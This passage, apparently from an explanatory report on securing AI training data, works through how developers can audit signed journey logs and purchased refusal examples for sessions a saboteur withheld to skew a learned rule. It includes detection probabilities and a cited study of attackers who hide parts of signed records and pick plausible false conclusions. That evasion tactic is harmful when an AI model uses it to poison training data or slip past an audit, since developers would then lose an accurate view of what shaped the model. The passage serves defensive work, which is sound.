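The developer then picks journeys from the register at random and checks whether each one is in the log. If 5% are missing, checking 60 journeys has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one that is missing. If a smaller share is missing, the developer needs to check more journeys to have the same chance of finding one.

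| Share of sessions withheld | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A saboteur who targets one rule may need to withhold very little. Suppose a supplier makes 10,000 journeys, and the bridge is the fastest route on only 15 of them. Withholding the ten of those 15 that crossed it hides 0.1% of the journeys, and checking 60 journeys at random would have only a 6% chance of finding a gap. But if the developer can pick out those 15 journeys in the register, checking three of them has a 98% chance of finding one. Audits should therefore concentrate on situations where a few missing sessions could change a rule.

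Comparing overall statistics is a weaker audit than checking individual sessions. Koyuncu and colleagues studied attackers that hide parts of signed records, and considered an auditor who uses independent data to check whether the learner's conclusions are plausible. Their attacker plans for this by choosing the false conclusion closest to the truth among those that serve its purpose. Checking individual sessions doesn't have this weakness, because a withheld session is missing from the log even if it barely changes the statistics.

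Recorders break and files get lost, so a gap doesn't prove sabotage. If ordinary faults lose 2% of sessions, 60 checks have a 70% chance of finding at least one gap. Gaps are more suspicious when the missing sessions have something in common. If ten of the fifteen bridge journeys are missing and toll records show that all ten crossed the bridge, chance is an unlikely explanation. Ordinary drivers cross it on 66.5% of trips, so ten randomly lost trips would all be crossings only about 2% of the time.

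### What the checks cost

A log of every journey can reveal where drivers live, worship or see a doctor. Sending only hashes to the outside log protects most of this information, since a hash doesn't reveal the route, but an auditor still has to see some journeys to check them. Contributors could also mark a journey as private instead of handing it over, so the developer would know how many were missing, but a saboteur could mark every bridge crossing as private.

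Provenance checks burden small contributors most. A haulage company can fit tamper-resistant recorders to its lorries, but a hobbyist probably won't buy special equipment or prove their identity just to share thirty robot demonstrations. If developers reject unsigned data, they may come to depend on a few large suppliers, which would make it easier for one supplier to control all the evidence about a rule. A developer could accept hobbyists' data without these checks but limit how much that data can change a rule.

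Nobody can log everything that people might have put on the web, so auditors can't check web data for completeness. Hashes can still show whether a page has changed since a curator saved it.

The strictest checks are most practical for the small part of the data that teaches prohibitions. A developer that buys a few hundred refusals from a translation firm could assign every request itself, log each draft, and have a second firm answer a random sample of the requests. This would cost far less than tracing billions of web pages, and it would show which examples the translation firm had left out.
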